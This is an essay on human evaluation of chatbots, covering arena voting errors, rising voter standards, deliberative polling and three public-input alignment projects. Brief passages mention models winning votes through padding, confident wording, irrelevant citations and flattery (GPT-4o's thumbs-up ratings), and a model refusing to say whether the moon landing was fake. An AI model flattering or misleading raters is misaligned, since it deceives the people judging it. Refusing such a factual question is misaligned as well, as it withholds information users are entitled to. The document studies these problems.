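Antidote's raters submit questions from their own past, often after they have learned how things turned out, and judge which answer they would still be glad of a month later. In one case, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the citations in an answer about repairing dopamine receptors and found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. Search Arena's voters tended to overlook this fault.

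### Two defences of the ordinary voter

Miroyan and colleagues argue that an outsider can't simply overrule a voter, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted from it. Someone who asks for "a short history of Portugal" may be writing a school essay or planning a holiday. A historian could prefer the more rigorous answer even though the other was more useful to that person. Some of the 32% disagreement with experts may therefore not reflect mistakes by voters. The argument is much weaker for the cake pan example, since the voter presumably wanted a cake that fitted the pan.

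A ranking can be right even when many votes are wrong, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, as they did in Galaxy Zoo. If each voter recognises the better of two models only 55% of the time, that model has about a 99.9% chance of being ahead after 1,000 votes. But if padding and confident wording lower voters' accuracy to 48%, the worse model will be ahead about nine times in ten after the same number of votes, and collecting more votes will make the wrong result more likely.

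Irrelevant citations can mislead a crowd in the same way, because every model that adds them benefits. Style control can't distinguish them from relevant citations unless somebody checks which citations support the claims they accompany.

### Voters who became harder to please

Voters may also judge the same answers differently as time passes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

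Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, because it also appeared with easy English prompts, at 1.30 points a month. A change in who was voting doesn't seem to explain it either, because voters the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. However, the data identified voters by network address, so some may have been households or offices. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers think better chatbots raised people's expectations, but they can't rule out that voters had learned to read more critically.

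The relative results were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

A voter's standard for an acceptable answer can rise without changing which of two answers they prefer. Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 out of 10 and another 5, and rejects anything below 4. The voter chooses the 6. A year later, after using better chatbots, the same person rejects anything below 7 and clicks "both are bad", but would still pick the 6 if a choice were required. People can compare two answers without using the standard they need to call an answer bad.

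This is a reason to be careful with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect absolute ratings. A company could leave its chatbot unchanged, see its ratings fall and conclude that something had broken. It could also miss real progress. The average model in Chatbot Arena's August 2024 battles would have scored about 78% against the average model from May 2023, yet the share of battles in which people rejected both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6% over that period.

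Operators can correct for rising standards by keeping some old models in the arena. Suppose the rejection rate for one chatbot rises from 15% to 25%, while the rate for unchanged reference models rises by 8 points. Rising standards would account for 8 of the 10 points, leaving 2 for the chatbot itself. In a test on 18 unchanged models, which used only battles between other models to estimate the shift in standards, this correction reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Showing voters the same saved answers over time would be a stricter check, because even an unchanged model otherwise faces new questions.

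Voters who have seen what a good chatbot can do know better what to expect from one, so their rising standards aren't necessarily a fault. But rising standards cause problems for developers who combine old and new ratings, since an answer that people accepted in 2023 might fail in 2024.

People could also change their minds in opposite directions without changing the overall ranking. SciArena tested individual consistency more directly by asking its researchers to judge 400 pairs of answers again at least two weeks later. They gave the same verdict 94% of the time, which makes them much more consistent than people judging moral dilemmas, though some may have remembered their earlier choice. Consistent voters can still be wrong, for example if they always prefer the answer with more links.

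### How to measure a change of mind

Deliberative polling tests what happens when people get information and time. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s for questions of public policy. It usually works like this:

1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population and ask for their opinions.
2. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss the subject in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other.
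3. Participants answer the original questions again.
4. Where possible, a control group answers both times without taking part in the discussions.

Suppose organisers ask 100 people to compare two chatbot answers about a medical treatment. At first, 60 prefer answer A. After learning more, 24 people switch from A to B and 4 switch from B to A. In a control group of the same size with the same initial split, 5 people switch in each direction.

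| | Deliberating group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A at first | 60 | 60 |
| Switch from A to B | 24 | 5 |
| Switch from B to A | 4 | 5 |
| Prefer A at the end | 40 | 60 |
| People who changed their minds | 28 | 10 |

The control group shows that about ten people would have changed their answers anyway, but that this ordinary wavering doesn't explain the 20-point fall in support for A. An ordinary poll would have recorded only the initial 60% support, and a developer who trained on that result would have taught the chatbot to give the answer that people later abandoned.

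A change of mind doesn't prove that someone's judgement has improved, since slanted briefing material or a persuasive person in a small group could cause it. The method is also slow and expensive, so a developer could use it for a few important questions but not for millions of pairs of answers.

### Three projects that asked the public

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each tried something between a quick vote and full deliberation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to write and vote on principles for an Anthropic chatbot. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people ranked answers to contentious prompts, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment,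 an open dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 3,603 people in five countries |
| Pay | Unclear | Not disclosed | $28 to $90 an hour |
| What they judged | Principles proposed by the organisers and other participants | Four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Four answers to each prompt, some of which they wrote |
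| How the project combined their views | Selected principles with support in both opinion groups | Looked for patterns of disagreement with the Model Spec | Kept each person's choices separate |
| Result | A model trained on the principles | Changes to the Model Spec | Data for other developers to use |

All three projects chose their participants, so they avoid some of the self-selection in arenas. Anthropic's sample, from a survey company, matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. But the organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. OpenAI's participants had to read English, even in countries where most people speak another language. Meta hired annotators through a labelling platform and built smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and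 ethnicity.

Survey companies usually reward their panelists, but it isn't clear what Anthropic's participants received. The project paid the separate group who compared the finished models at least $15.50 an hour. Among the main participants in the three projects, only Meta's annotators were definitely paid.

Anthropic's participants got instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, but no examples of how a chatbot would behave under a given principle. People can easily agree that an AI should be impartial without knowing whether that means explaining both sides of an argument or refusing to discuss it. OpenAI's participants, by contrast, saw specific answers and explained their rankings, but they judged each case in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotic content without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

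Meta trained its annotators before they started, checked their attention and collected written reasons for 44% of the comparisons. Its researchers also noticed that people can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. For example, if two people write that they are struggling with a loss, one might want a reply that draws on their faith and the other might want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, the religious person's vote only shows which one they disliked least.

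To see how common this was, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad scales of values. When a model wrote four answers separately, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Meta used this approach in Community Alignment, and it is probably the easiest of the three projects' ideas for an arena to copy.

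**Aggregation.** Anthropic's participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the organisers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates and unusable entries. A program called Polis then divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. The project scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose 99% of one group and 50% of the other support a statement. If the first group is twice as large, 83% of all participants support the statement, but it scores only about 0.50. A statement that 86% of both groups support scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. This scoring method is simple and related to the bridging used by Community Notes.

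*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula makes it harder for one large group to dominate another, but a minority spread across both groups still can't block a principle. If 10% of each group opposes a principle, the score is 0.81 and the principle passes, however strongly those people feel.

OpenAI kept more control. It had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and found that participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Meta released individual choices without aggregating them, including those for 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so other developers have to decide how to combine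 the judgements.

**Effect on models.** The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's project, in which Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their principles. One used the public's principles and the other used the company's. They scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer contentious factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and they didn't ask the participants whether they liked the result.

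OpenAI changed its written rules but didn't report how much the changes altered its models' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback. Meta's researchers showed that more varied answers make it easier to train a model towards particular values. The trained models beat the originals about half the time with ordinary sets of answers, and about 70% to 90% of the time with varied ones. But an AI judge chose the preferred answers, so the experiment doesn't show what training on the annotators' own choices would do.

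### The missing comparison

None of the three projects had participants discuss the questions with each other or measured their opinions before and after they learned more. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce "a more reflective public voice", and OpenAI also says people need more time to deliberate. The projects improved on arenas mainly in who took part and, for OpenAI and Meta, in asking for reasons. Writing a reason may make people think harder, but it may just make them better at defending a first impression.

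A direct test would have the same people vote quickly on pairs of answers and then vote again after checking the facts. Search Arena and SciArena didn't do this. SciArena's repeat test came closest, but the researchers who voted twice received no new information before their second vote. Surge's raters often know how their problem turned out, but Surge doesn't compare their verdicts with quick votes by the same people. A developer therefore can't learn from these studies what share of quick votes would stay the same after reflection.

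Arena could run such a test on a small scale by inviting a random sample of voters to review their own battles. Half would get a specialist's note on any errors, and the other half would get only more time. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of information from that of thinking longer. Voters who agreed to return might be unusually conscientious, so the result would probably understate how much the average visitor missed.

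### Which questions suit a quick vote

Until someone runs that test, the best guide is whether voters can observe what they are judging when they vote. They usually can for tone. If a condolence message sounds cold to the person who asked for it, that is a good reason to prefer another, and an expert's opinion adds little. Clarity is similar, because readers know whether they could follow an explanation, although a clear explanation can still be false.

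The best time to ask whether an answer was useful depends on when its benefit appears. Someone who needs a title for a talk can recognise a good one at once. Someone who asks how to remove a stain, fix a boiler or prepare for an interview can judge the advice better after trying it, so asking them a few days later would be more informative than an immediate vote. The delay also gives the effect of flattery time to wear off, which GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings did not.

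Quick votes are a poor way to judge factual accuracy unless voters already know the answer or can easily check it. They can check the cake-pan question in a minute with a calculator. But a pharmacologist may need an hour to check a claim about dopamine receptors, and votes from a thousand more people who don't open the citations are no substitute for that check.

Safety is even harder to judge, because an ordinary conversation may never expose a dangerous failure. This may be why HUMAINE's participants so often declared a tie on safety. Specialists who deliberately look for failures will learn more than visitors who do not encounter any.

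Votes are also weak evidence about harm to other people, even when the voter is careful and well informed. A campaigner might rightly judge that one chatbot writes more persuasive political messages than another. But the vote leaves out the people who would receive those messages, and they should also have a say in whether the chatbot writes a million of them, each tailored to a different reader.
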